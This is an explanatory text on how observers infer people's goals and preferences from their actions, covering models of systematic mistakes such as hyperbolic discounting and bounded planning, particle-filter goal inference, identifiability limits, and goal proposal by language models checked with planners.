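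In conversation, a question may rest on a mistaken belief. Martha Pollack's *A Model Of Plan Inference* treats having a plan as intending to do certain things, believing that one can do them and believing that they will achieve one's goal. In one example, a computer user wants to stop Tom from reading her mail file and asks how to make it readable only by faculty. If this setting doesn't exist, whoever answers should tell her so and suggest a password-protected directory. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager, they should warn her that file permissions won't keep him out, instead of only giving her the command.

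Sometimes the observer can't find any belief that would make sense of the request. Pollack's example is someone who wants to talk to Kathy and so asks how to stand on his head. The sensible reply is to ask what he means. Pollack's program treats its own beliefs as always complete and correct, but she notes that a more general system would sometimes have to change its beliefs when they conflict with the user's. Likewise, the husband should consider that someone may have put the milk back in the fridge.

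Software assistants today face the same problem. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees a missing-module error and asks an assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing. The assistant should switch to the right environment. In real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47 percent of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The assistants noticed and adapted in only 19.1 percent of those cases.

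They then built 390 test scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief. Telling a language model to infer the user's beliefs and background before answering usually improved its solutions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score rose from 24 to 37. Because every scenario contains a false belief, the scores don't measure how often a model would "correct" a user who was right. Wrong guesses can also do harm. Average scores fell when the researchers gave models descriptions of beliefs and backgrounds taken from other users' scenarios.

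## Choosing a model of the person's mistakes

People who know all the relevant facts still make mistakes. The softmax rule treats these mistakes as random and independent of one another, with worse mistakes being rarer. But many mistakes are systematic, meaning that a person repeats them whenever the same circumstances arise. A cook with a short planning horizon melts the butter before checking for eggs. A student puts off an essay every evening, always meaning to start tomorrow. A driver who has changed jobs turns towards the old office out of habit, and someone who underestimates travel times allows ten minutes for a journey that takes twenty.

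Suppose a woman leaves home for lunch at a café five minutes away and passes a bakery after three minutes. Lunch is worth 10 to her and a pastry is worth 6, but she divides the value of anything by one plus the number of minutes until she gets it. At home, lunch counts as 10/6, or 1.67, and a pastry as 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets out for the café. At the bakery door, the pastry counts as 6 and lunch, still two minutes away, counts as 10/3, or 3.33, so she buys the pastry.

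Two observers see what she does at the door. Both start with a 90 percent probability that lunch has a value of 10 to her and a pastry has a value of 6, and a 10 percent probability that these values are reversed. Both use the softmax rule with β = 1, but only one knows how she treats delays. The table shows the probability each assigns to her preferring lunch.

| Observer | After one pastry | After two | After ten |
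|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores delay | 14% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| Allows for delay | 89% | 89% | 82% |

The first observer expects a woman who prefers lunch to buy the pastry only 1.8 percent of the time, so it takes repeated purchases as evidence that she prefers pastries. Watching her for longer makes this observer more certain of the wrong answer. The second observer expects her to buy it about 94 percent of the time if she prefers lunch and nearly always if she prefers pastries, so each purchase is only weak evidence of that preference.

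Behaviour that looks like a mistake may be rational given the actor's own costs. *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered's survey of assumptions in goal recognition, points out that observers usually apply their own costs instead. A man with a bad knee who walks a long way round to avoid some stairs is acting rationally, but an observer who counts only distance would call it an error. The survey also warns that researchers use "noise" both for events that a sensor wrongly reported and for inefficient actions that really happened. A method that can handle faulty sensors may still fail when the actor takes a detour.

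### Building a bias into the planner

The bakery example uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply over the first short delay and then more slowly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) combines this discounting with false beliefs in a Bayesian model of preferences. In this model, a *naive* person expects to keep her present preferences, so she takes the short route past the bakery and gives in. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the bakery. The longer route is informative because someone who simply preferred pastries would have no reason to take it.

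Their program infers the person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise together. In one test, a person ate at a donut shop twice and once took a long way round to eat at a vegetarian café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent (±7 points) thought the person preferred the café. This is close to the program's answer but also consistent with an even split.

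Temptation explains the woman's actions only if her values fall within a certain range. If a pastry is worth 6 to her, lunch has to be worth more than 9 for her to set out for the café and less than 18 for her to give in at the door. In a study by Evans and colleagues, people given no background information about the walker offered explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences more often than explanations based on temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher. People who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated temptation highest.

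*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a *resolute* actor, who sticks to her initial preferences. It proves that the naive, sophisticated and resolute actors all behave optimally if value falls by the same proportion with each period of delay. An impatient person can therefore be consistent, and the reversal at the bakery door comes from the shape of the discounting.

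Modeling other biases requires changing other parts of the planning calculation. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight types of irrational actor by changing one part of value iteration at a time. The table describes most of them.

| Part of the calculation | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Better actions are only more likely | Random slips |
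| Probabilities of outcomes | The likeliest outcome seems more certain than it is | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are | Optimism |
| Values of outcomes | Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding up over time | The best moment counts for most | Neglect of duration |
| Steps considered | The calculation stops early | Short planning horizon |
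| Treatment of delay | Value drops steeply, then slowly | Hyperbolic discounting |

Habit doesn't fit this scheme well, because a person acting out of habit may not be comparing options. An observer could model habit as a fixed chance that she repeats whatever she did last time.

### An actor who plans a little at a time

Value iteration is too slow for large domains, and people probably don't plan that way. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems by assuming that the actor plans a short way ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again.

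Their main test domain is a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The actor wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. She first draws a random *search budget*, the number of states she will consider before she acts. She then explores states, favouring those with a low f, the cost of reaching the state plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the gem. The probability of exploring a state next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), so a larger γ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, she follows the path to the last state she chose, then searches again from there.

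The rough estimate ignores doors, so an actor with a small budget may use her only key on the first of two doors and get stuck. Once she has wasted the key, no plan that includes her actions can reach the gem, so the cost-difference method gives her true goal a likelihood of zero. In the new model, wasting the key is an ordinary result of not looking far enough ahead.

There are too many possible partial plans to add up, so the observer tracks a sample of them with a *particle filter*. Each particle is one hypothesis about the actor's goal and her plan so far. The algorithm, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works like this:

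1. It draws a goal for each particle from the prior and gives every particle the same weight.
2. At each new observation, it moves every particle forward one step. If a particle's plan has run out, the algorithm runs another limited search to extend it.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if that particle's prediction is correct.
4. It adds up the weights for each goal and divides by the total to get the posterior.

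Suppose there are ten particles for each of the three gems, and the actor turns left. Two red particles, five yellow and eight blue predicted this. If the observation has a probability of 0.9 under a correct prediction and 0.1 under a wrong one, the total weights are 2.6 for red, 5.0 for yellow and 7.4 for blue. The posteriors are 17, 33 and 49 percent.

After many steps, a few particles may hold nearly all the weight. SIPS can then draw a new set in which it is more likely to copy heavier particles. This risks losing the true goal early on, so SIPS can also propose changes to the particles. It may switch a particle to a goal near the actor's current position, or make a new plan from the point where the old one stopped matching her path.

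Most steps need little computing because most plans already extend to the next action. In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS needed 3.3 seconds of preparation, while a softmax observer using value iteration needed 55 minutes. The researchers also tested a softmax observer that received the actor's whole path beforehand, an unrealistic advantage that let it concentrate its planning on the states she would visit. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

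| Domain | SIPS | Softmax | Softmax given the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, 67%, 2.6 s | 33%, 92%, 0.2 s | 42%, 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 33%, 154 s | 44%, 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 78%, 91%, 4.2 s | 42%, 56%, 64 s | 73%, 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion (20 goals) | 65%, 87%, 28 s | 5%, 5%, 1,069 s | 94%, 100%, 6.0 s |

SIPS beat the ordinary softmax observer by a wide margin in the three larger domains, mainly because value iteration didn't finish there. But the softmax observer given the path was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains by the three-quarter point. So these figures are better evidence that SIPS saves computation than that its model of mistakes is more accurate. The test also favoured SIPS, because some of the paths were optimal and the rest came from the kind of actor SIPS assumes, with the same settings.

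Failed and wandering paths are better evidence about the model of mistakes. In one, the actor walks past the door to the red gem and then wastes a key on the first door to the blue gem. SIPS dropped red when she passed its door and settled on blue when she used the key. In another, she turns back to fetch a second key. The softmax observer with the path still favoured the yellow gem after she turned back, because the softmax rule makes it fairly likely that an actor will undo her own steps. Across ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, SIPS correlated at 0.89 with the average judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for this softmax observer.

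SIPS also did fairly well on paths produced by five people. After observing three quarters of a path, it ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in Block Words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't give softmax results for the same paths, so it isn't clear which model fits real people's behavior better.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds of mistake to this model. The actor may briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, or she may carry out an action she didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. The three kinds of mistake lead to different behavior. For example, someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys has probably made a careless movement, while someone who turns back at the bus stop has more likely failed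 to plan.

In one Block Words example, the actor means to spell "pear" from top to bottom but builds "paer". People who saw this remained confident that the word was "pear". The softmax model favoured words such as "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" takes only four moves, while turning it into "pear" takes six. Stacking the blocks one by one in a new tower reverses their order, which spells "reap". A model based on the number of moves left cannot represent a spelling mistake.

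The full model's correlation with people's average judgments was 0.87 in the maze (18 participants) and 0.86 in Block Words (27 participants). It did best on failed plans in the maze and on misspellings in Block Words. Simpler models did slightly better on paths with only careless actions. The softmax model also did well when a Block Words actor planned badly but corrected the mistake within one or two moves, because such a short detour looks like a careless action. The full model's extra detail is therefore most useful when a mistake lasts several steps or can't be undone.

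Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the participants' answers, but the full model's advantage held for most of the settings they tried. Participants didn't have to identify the kind of mistake to infer the goal. When asked about a path with a mistake in it, 81 percent noticed the mistake in the maze and 70 percent in Block Words, but they correctly identified careless actions only 20 percent of the time.

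### Why behaviour alone can't identify the mistakes

An observer might try to infer both the person's goal and her way of planning from her actions, instead of choosing one model of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this is impossible without further assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The observer sees the behaviour, p(R), but not p or R. Consider three explanations of a woman who makes tea every morning:

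- she wants tea and is good at getting what she wants
- she wants to avoid tea and always does what is worst for achieving that
- she doesn't want anything and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce tea

The second explanation flips both the reward and the planner. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), and the behaviour is identical. The third has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it. All three can match everything she does in every kitchen, so we can't distinguish them by watching her on more mornings.

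Scientists often choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it needs only two extra minus signs. The third can't be much more complex than the first either, because its program doesn't need a huge list of rules. It can use the sensible planner and reward to calculate the behaviour, then label the result a fixed rule.

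They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably *more* complex than the third, because it has to specify exactly how biased the person is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this with examples and call it a conjecture. Even if it is false, the problem remains, because simplicity doesn't separate R from −R.

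The argument is a serious problem for a program that learns both the planner and the reward from scratch, but less so for ordinary goal inference, which starts with a fixed planner and a list of goals. An observer who assumes that people choose efficient actions can still distinguish making tea from filling a hot-water bottle. But the resulting probabilities are only as reliable as that assumption, which the observer can't verify from the actions alone.

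This difficulty matters in practice when two plausible explanations predict the same actions. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. She may like smoking, or she may be giving in to a temptation and regretting it. If both explanations make each cigarette equally likely, watching her smoke can't show which is right. If she says she wants to quit, that helps only if the observer assumes she means it, because speech is also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

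The main reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point themselves and call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. For example, most people would reject the idea that someone spends her life skilfully pursuing the opposite of what she wants. Shared assumptions rule out the strangest explanations, but they don't settle every case, because people disagree about which choices are rational and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

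### Learning a bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested which assumptions a program needs in order to learn a person's biases. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. To this they added either tasks in which the person's rewards are already known or the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

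One study simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolic planners, each with and without softmax noise. A neural network learned to imitate the planner, and the program then searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

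| Program's approach | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume softmax choice | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from nothing | 3% |

The last row is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Starting from an optimal planner was enough to avoid it in these tests.

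Learning a bias also has a drawback, because the neural network only approximates planning. For simulated people who behaved optimally, the share was 98 percent with an exact planner and 87 percent with a network trained on known rewards. The exact planner still reached 96 percent for naive hyperbolic planners and 98 percent for overconfident ones, even though it ignored their biases. If a biased person eventually reaches the best square and stays there, the observer can still see what she wants. In these grids, unmodelled softmax noise could lower the share far more than an unmodelled bias, though the effect depended on the person's bias. With noise, the exact planner's share fell to about 9 percent for people who had no other bias and for overconfident ones, and to 48 percent for naive hyperbolic planners, but it was still 92 percent for underconfident people.

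### When the model of the person is wrong

Chan and colleagues measured the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function, and their result was less encouraging. They simulated biased people in small random environments, a grid and a driving task. An observer that wrongly assumed softmax choice often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Shah and colleagues instead measured how well a planner does with the inferred rewards, and a planner can do well even if the observer is too confident about some of them.

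With the correct model, however, some biased people revealed more about their preferences than perfectly rational ones. In the driving task, a simulated driver had one of four preferences, which differed in how much she cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into the next lane in much the same way, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing. Among drivers who planned three steps ahead, only those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. The observer's typical probability for the true preference was 25 percent for the seven-step drivers, no better than guessing, and 50 percent for the three-step drivers.

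Random mistakes can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. A perfectly rational woman who prefers tea to coffee always chooses tea, however slight her preference. If instead her choices follow the softmax rule with β = 1 and she chooses tea 73 percent of the time, the observer can infer that tea's utility to her is 1 higher than coffee's.

An approximate model of the bias is often good enough. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed softmax choice. So did an observer who knew the person was short-sighted but was wrong about whether she ignored distant rewards or only discounted them heavily. All the people in these studies were simulated, partly because researchers can't look up a real person's true reward function to check the answer.

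Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which errors an observer can tolerate, given unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function. An observer who assumes softmax choice will infer a reward function with the right best actions as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, even if her slips don't follow the softmax formula. The woman at the bakery door doesn't meet this condition, because the action she takes most often isn't the best one for her.

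A helper who can't provide the best option may also need to know how the others rank. The softmax model still gives the right ranking if the value of β is wrong, but any other error in the model can make the ranking wrong. With a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any error can lead to wrong conclusions, even about which actions are best.

None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the observer is wrong about how the person discounts the future or about what actions do. This is worrying because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem counts an answer as right only if the inferred reward function has exactly the same best behaviour as the true one, and Skalse and Abate expect small errors about discounting or the effects of actions to produce similar behaviour. They also note that if only one transition between states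 has any reward, such as the step that completes a goal, the discount rate does not affect which behaviour is best, so an error in it may do no harm.

These models also assume that the person always follows the same rule. Someone using a new coffee machine may press the wrong buttons on Monday and the right ones by Friday, although she wanted the same coffee all week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning. Its method needs weaker assumptions than earlier work on assisting such a person, which assumed that the learner was either noisily optimal or always chose what had worked best so far.

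### Signs of a wrong model

A very low fitted β can mean that the observer is treating systematic errors as noise. In the maze experiment by Alanqary and colleagues, the best-fitting β for the softmax model was 0.125, the lowest of the six values they tried. At that value, an actor is only about 1.3 times as likely to take the best step as one that wastes two steps. Some actors in the experiment collected keys and opened doors in a sensible order, so it isn't believable that they acted this randomly. The researchers fitted β to participants' judgments, but the same check applies when an observer fits it to an actor's own choices. The observer can also check whether the errors recur in the same situations, as systematic errors do, or are scattered, as random slips should be.

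Posteriors that swing between goals are another warning. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, applied Ramírez and Geffner's formula to an actor who zigzags across a grid with three goals. With β = 1, one goal had a probability of 98 percent, and a few steps later another had more than 99 percent. The actor may have changed her mind, but if the swings keep happening, the observer shouldn't be so confident each time.

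They also found that the formula can give the likelier goal a higher probability when an actor wastes time. If the observed actions add nothing to the cost of goal A and 2 to the cost of goal B, the formula gives A a probability of 81 percent. If the actor then walks in a circle that adds 3 to both costs, A's probability rises to 88 percent, although the circle has nothing to do with either goal. This happens because the 1 in the denominator of 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)) matters less as the added cost Δ grows.

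Masters and Sardina removed the 1 and made β depend on the actor's efficiency. For each goal, their program divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. It then raises the highest ratio to a power the user chooses. If that ratio is 0.5 and the power is 2, β is 0.25. By the end of the zigzag, the three probabilities ranged from 29 to 36 percent, compared with 2 to 61 percent under the original formula. The ranking of the goals stays the same, so the program can still switch between them, but with less confidence. The method doesn't identify the kind of mistake the actor is making, so it couldn't reveal that the woman at the bakery prefers lunch.

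An observer can also test the model by predicting what the person will do next. If the model gives its predictions a probability of 99 percent and a quarter of them are wrong, the model is flawed. The most useful tests are in new circumstances. For example, if the bakery closes for a week, an observer who thinks the woman prefers pastries might expect her to look for another bakery, while one who allows for temptation would expect her to go on to the café.

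An observer can predict a person's actions well and still infer the wrong goal. When Shah and colleagues' program learned the planner and rewards together from scratch, it predicted 72 percent of an optimal person's actions in new grids, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner predicted only 26 percent of the actions, yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned 98 percent of the maximum reward. To check the inferred goals, an observer needs some cases where it already knows what the person wanted.

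## Generating candidate goals when the list is open-ended

An observer can't infer a goal without considering it, even with a perfect model of the person's mistakes. In a maze with three marked exits, the candidate goals are obvious, but nobody can list everything a person might want to do in a kitchen. There, the observer needs a way to generate goals as well as compare them.

### When the true goal is missing

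In the earlier example, the husband considers only tea, a hot-water bottle and the houseplant, so he is 98 percent sure that his wife is making tea when she is really descaling the kettle. Suppose she then pours vinegar into the kettle and empties it into the sink a few minutes later. If both actions have a probability of 0.001 under each of the three goals, tea stays at 98 percent, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other.

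The warning sign is a drop in the denominator of Bayes' rule, the overall probability of the new observation. It was 0.50 for filling the kettle, 0.43 for opening the cupboard and 0.001 for pouring in the vinegar. The posteriors alone don't show this drop.

One remedy is to add a goal called "something else". Suppose the husband gives it a prior of 5 percent and scales down the other priors so that they total 95 percent. He also assumes that a person with an unknown goal is equally likely to take any of 20 actions, so each action has a probability of 5 percent under "something else".

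| After she... | Tea, original list | Tea, longer list | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens the cupboard | 98% | 98% | 0.06% |
| pours in vinegar | 98% | 95% | 3% |
| empties the kettle | 98% | 39% | 61% |

Two strange actions are enough to overturn his belief that she is making tea. But "something else" doesn't predict what she will do next, so he still doesn't know how to help. "Something else" also becomes more likely only when the listed goals explain her actions badly. If she were making instant noodles, she would fill the kettle, switch it on and open a cupboard, and he would go on believing that she was making tea. A distracted person making tea may also do strange things.

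The result depends heavily on how the observer counts the possible actions. If the husband thinks she could have taken any of 200 actions instead of 20, the probability of "something else" falls from 61 percent to 0.02 percent.

People seem to have a more specific fallback. When they can't explain intentional movements, they see the movements themselves as the goal, according to Schachner and Carey's *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions* (2013). Someone stepping back and forth across an empty floor might be dancing, for example. This kind of goal predicts more of the same movement, but it could explain any movement, so a Bayesian observer has to give it a low prior, as with a hypothesis that places a subgoal at every square of a maze.

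### The cost of a longer list

The observer could instead list far more goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) states that, with a bounded planner, the computation needed for exact inference is proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the planning budget for each step and T is the number of steps. With 12 steps and a budget of 100 search operations per step, three goals require up to 3,600 operations and 800 goals require up to 960,000.

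That is manageable, but G can grow quickly. Between 150 and 800 English words can be spelled with 9 to 11 lettered blocks. If a person may or may not have each of 20 goals, there are about a million combinations, and with 50 goals there are about 10¹⁵. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates this kind of growth with a calculation whose running time doubles each time the input grows by one. It takes 10.5 seconds for an input of size 20 and 130,312 days for an input of size 50.

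Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, investigated whether an algorithm could find the most probable combination of goals without checking every combination. In his example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, sees him reject a sour apple and then watches him happily eat a candy bar. She infers that he had two goals, to satisfy his hunger and to eat something sweet. Blokpoel showed that a computer can infer goals efficiently in Baker and colleagues' maze models, which allow only one goal at a time, or one subgoal within a larger goal. But when there can be any number of simultaneous goals, finding the most probable combination is *NP-hard*. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

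The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which is known to be hard. The solver has to make each of several statements true or false so that a whole set of conditions is met, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false". Blokpoel turns each statement into a goal that the actor may or may not have, and each condition into an action that the actor always takes if her goals meet the condition and never takes otherwise. An observer who sees all the actions and finds a set of goals that explains them has therefore solved the puzzle.

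Blokpoel found that the problem becomes easier if the actor has only a few goals at once, or if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest. Seeing only a few actions doesn't make it easier, and neither does seeing many.

However, both results also require each goal to have few possible values. For instance, the goal of having a drink might have the values tea, coffee and juice. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues assume this limit in a set of proofs published under the same title. Zeppi and Blokpoel describe a stricter analysis from 2013 that makes the condition explicit. Inference is tractable if each goal has few possible values and either there are few goals at once or the best explanation is highly probable.

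An open-ended list breaks this condition because there is no limit to what the person might want. Zeppi and Blokpoel considered whether shared customs could solve the problem by making people more alike. Customs may lead people to pursue fewer goals at once or make their actions less ambiguous, but Zeppi and Blokpoel knew of no custom-forming process that limits the number of possible values. Without such a process, some mental process has to pick out the few goals worth considering.

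A common reply is that people only approximate the Bayesian answer. Blokpoel objects that approximating the most probable explanation is also intractable in general, and that anyone who thinks people approximate should specify the method so that others can analyse it. That is a fair demand, but the proofs concern the worst case. They show that no algorithm is likely to handle every possible relation between goals and actions quickly, and inferring someone's goals in an ordinary kitchen may be much easier than solving a logic puzzle. Blokpoel predicts that people will become slow or inaccurate when an actor has many goals at once and no combination stands out.

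### Proposing goals from what the actor has done

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues specify one such approximation. They assume that people know which subgoals tend to go together, so a partly finished job brings complete goals to mind. A boiled kettle suggests tea, and a block marked N on top of one marked G suggests "song". The observer then checks, for each suggested goal, whether a person with that goal would have acted this way.

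Their algorithm extends the particle filter from the previous section. At each step, it does the following:

1. It proposes a few new words, usually by completing the tower that the actor has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the algorithm considers whether the actor moved the last block to reach one underneath. If that fails too, it completes a tower chosen at random.
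2. It simulates plans for each new word from the beginning and calculates how well they explain all the actions so far.
3. It divides this result, which includes the word's prior, by the probability of proposing the word. That gives the new word its weight.
4. It updates the weights of the older words using the latest action.
5. It draws a fixed number of words from the whole collection, favouring those with more weight, and merges any duplicates.

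The division in the third step is necessary because the algorithm is more likely to propose some words than others. If two words explain the actions equally well and have the same prior, but the algorithm is ten times as likely to propose the first, each copy of the second gets ten times the weight of each copy of the first.

In one example, the actor puts I on top of N and K, and the algorithm proposes "pink". The actor then puts T on P. A method that only completes words would keep "pink", since it still fits the letters I, N and K. But an actor who wanted "pink" would need P next and have no reason to cover it.

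Suppose, for example, that T was originally on top of W. An actor who wants "wink" has to move T anyway, and putting it on P is as good as putting it on the table. An actor who wants "pink" wastes four moves by lifting T, putting it on P, lifting it again and putting it down somewhere else. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, two moves that lead to a detour of this length are together about 55 times less probable than choosing the best move both times. "Pink" therefore loses nearly all its weight and is unlikely to be kept in the next draw.

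### How well this matches people's guesses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 people and 16 scenarios. Each person saw eight scenarios and could add or remove guesses whenever the animation paused. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so each scenario had between 145 and 807 possible answers. A correct guess earned a bonus, which was smaller for longer lists of guesses.

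The researchers compared the new algorithm with exact inference over every possible word and with proposals that no planner had checked. They measured how much each method's probabilities overlapped with people's average guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. If people split evenly between "take" and "make" and the model assigns all its probability to "take", the overlap is 0.33.

| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
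|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Proposals checked by planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| One half of the participants compared with the other | 0.44 |

The new algorithm's advantage over exact inference is small. Exact inference falls 0.13 short of the agreement between people, and the best-fitting version of the new algorithm, with an overlap of 0.35, closes about a third of that gap. The researchers also chose the proposal method and the number of samples to maximise the overlap. When the algorithm used two samples and completed random towers instead of the latest one, its overlap was 0.29, worse than exact inference.

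The methods' mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one scenario, the actor puts the letter M on F, which makes both "make" and "fake" less likely. People shifted towards "take", as did both methods that use planning, but the unchecked proposals did not. This is good evidence that people consider whether actions make sense for a goal, rather than just completing the letters they see.

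Other scenarios suggest that people don't consider every word. When the answer was "chump", most people didn't think of it until the last step, and the new algorithm with two samples didn't generate it until then either. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability two steps earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also designed "garden path" scenarios, in which the first few actions suggest one word but actually prepare for another. In one scenario, both people and the two-sample algorithm still gave too much weight to "atom" and "custom" at the eighth step. With more samples, the algorithm tends to avoid this error because it keeps proposing new words. People held on to their first ideas for longer, so they may not look for new goals after every action.

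The algorithm is also useful in practice. The table shows the average probability it gave to the true word and its computing time per action. The careful search looks ahead more selectively and updates the plan after every action.

| Method | Probability of the true word | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, fast search | 0.153 | 7.3 s |
| Exact inference, careful search | 0.186 | 38 s |
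| Proposals and planning, 2 samples, fast search | 0.177 | 0.08 s |
| Proposals and planning, 20 samples, careful search | 0.204 | 2.1 s |
| Proposals alone, 20 samples | 0.147 | 0.001 s |

An approximation can beat exact inference here because exact inference is only best on average if the true goals come from the assumed prior, and the researchers picked these 16 words themselves. With two samples, however, the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.22 across runs, so a single run is not reliable.

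### Goals written as programs

When the candidate goals are words, a dictionary lists them all, but many human goals have no such list, and some can't even be described as a final state. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. No final state of the world shows that he succeeded, but a short program can represent his goal by going through a record of his visits and counting the different spaces he used.

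Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual child's bedroom, and translated 98 of these games into programs. Each program specifies what the player should do and how it is scored, such as one point for every ball thrown from the rug that lands in the bin. The five most common building blocks of these programs, such as holding an object, accounted for 47.5 percent of all uses, but half of the 126 different building blocks appeared only once. So a small vocabulary covers a lot of what people invent, but a list of previous games would miss many new ones.

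The researchers also built a program that invents games. It learned to score games by comparing the human ones with randomly damaged versions of them, then searched for varied games with high scores. One hundred people rated a selection. Their ratings showed no significant difference between human games and invented games of the same general type on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Invented games of other types seemed less human-like.

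This work is about creating goals rather than inferring them from actions, but a learned score of this kind could also help an observer set the prior over goals. An observer who considers every program that someone could write needs to know which ones describe goals a person might plausibly have.

### A language model proposes and a planner tests

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers goals from actions in the form of short Python programs. A robot watches a person do a task one to three times, then has to do the same task with different objects in a different layout. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, proposes the programs. For example, a program might find all the utensils in a scene, sort them by size and require the robot to put them upright in a pot in that order.

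A planner then scores each program. It first checks whether the demonstration achieved the proposed goal, then generates other ways of achieving that goal to see whether the person's way was reasonably efficient. The system gives the scores and the reasons for any failures back to the language model, which proposes improved programs for the next round.

The third part of the score measures how specific a goal is. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. This fits "put the mug down", "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright". If one in ten efficient ways of putting the mug down ends on the coaster, and one in twenty of those keeps the mug upright, someone who only wanted to put the mug down would do both once in 200 times. The demonstration is therefore 200 times as probable under the most specific goal as under the vaguest.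 After three such demonstrations, the ratio is eight million to one, so coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation.

Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks that involved moving shapes around a tabletop. Ten of these included rules. In one, the circles belong in the top right corner if the scene contains a triangle, and the boxes belong there if it doesn't. The table shows how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in new scenes.

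| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Language model without planner scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks with added rules, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations hardly helped without the planner's scores. The method identified the task as well as people did only when it could give five answers, while people gave one.

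On a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of four tasks after one demonstration, while the versions without planner scores found none. With three demonstrations, the method's programs led to correct behaviour in 57 percent of new scenes, compared with 10 percent for the same language model without planner scores. Four tasks are too few for a precise success rate, but this difference is large.

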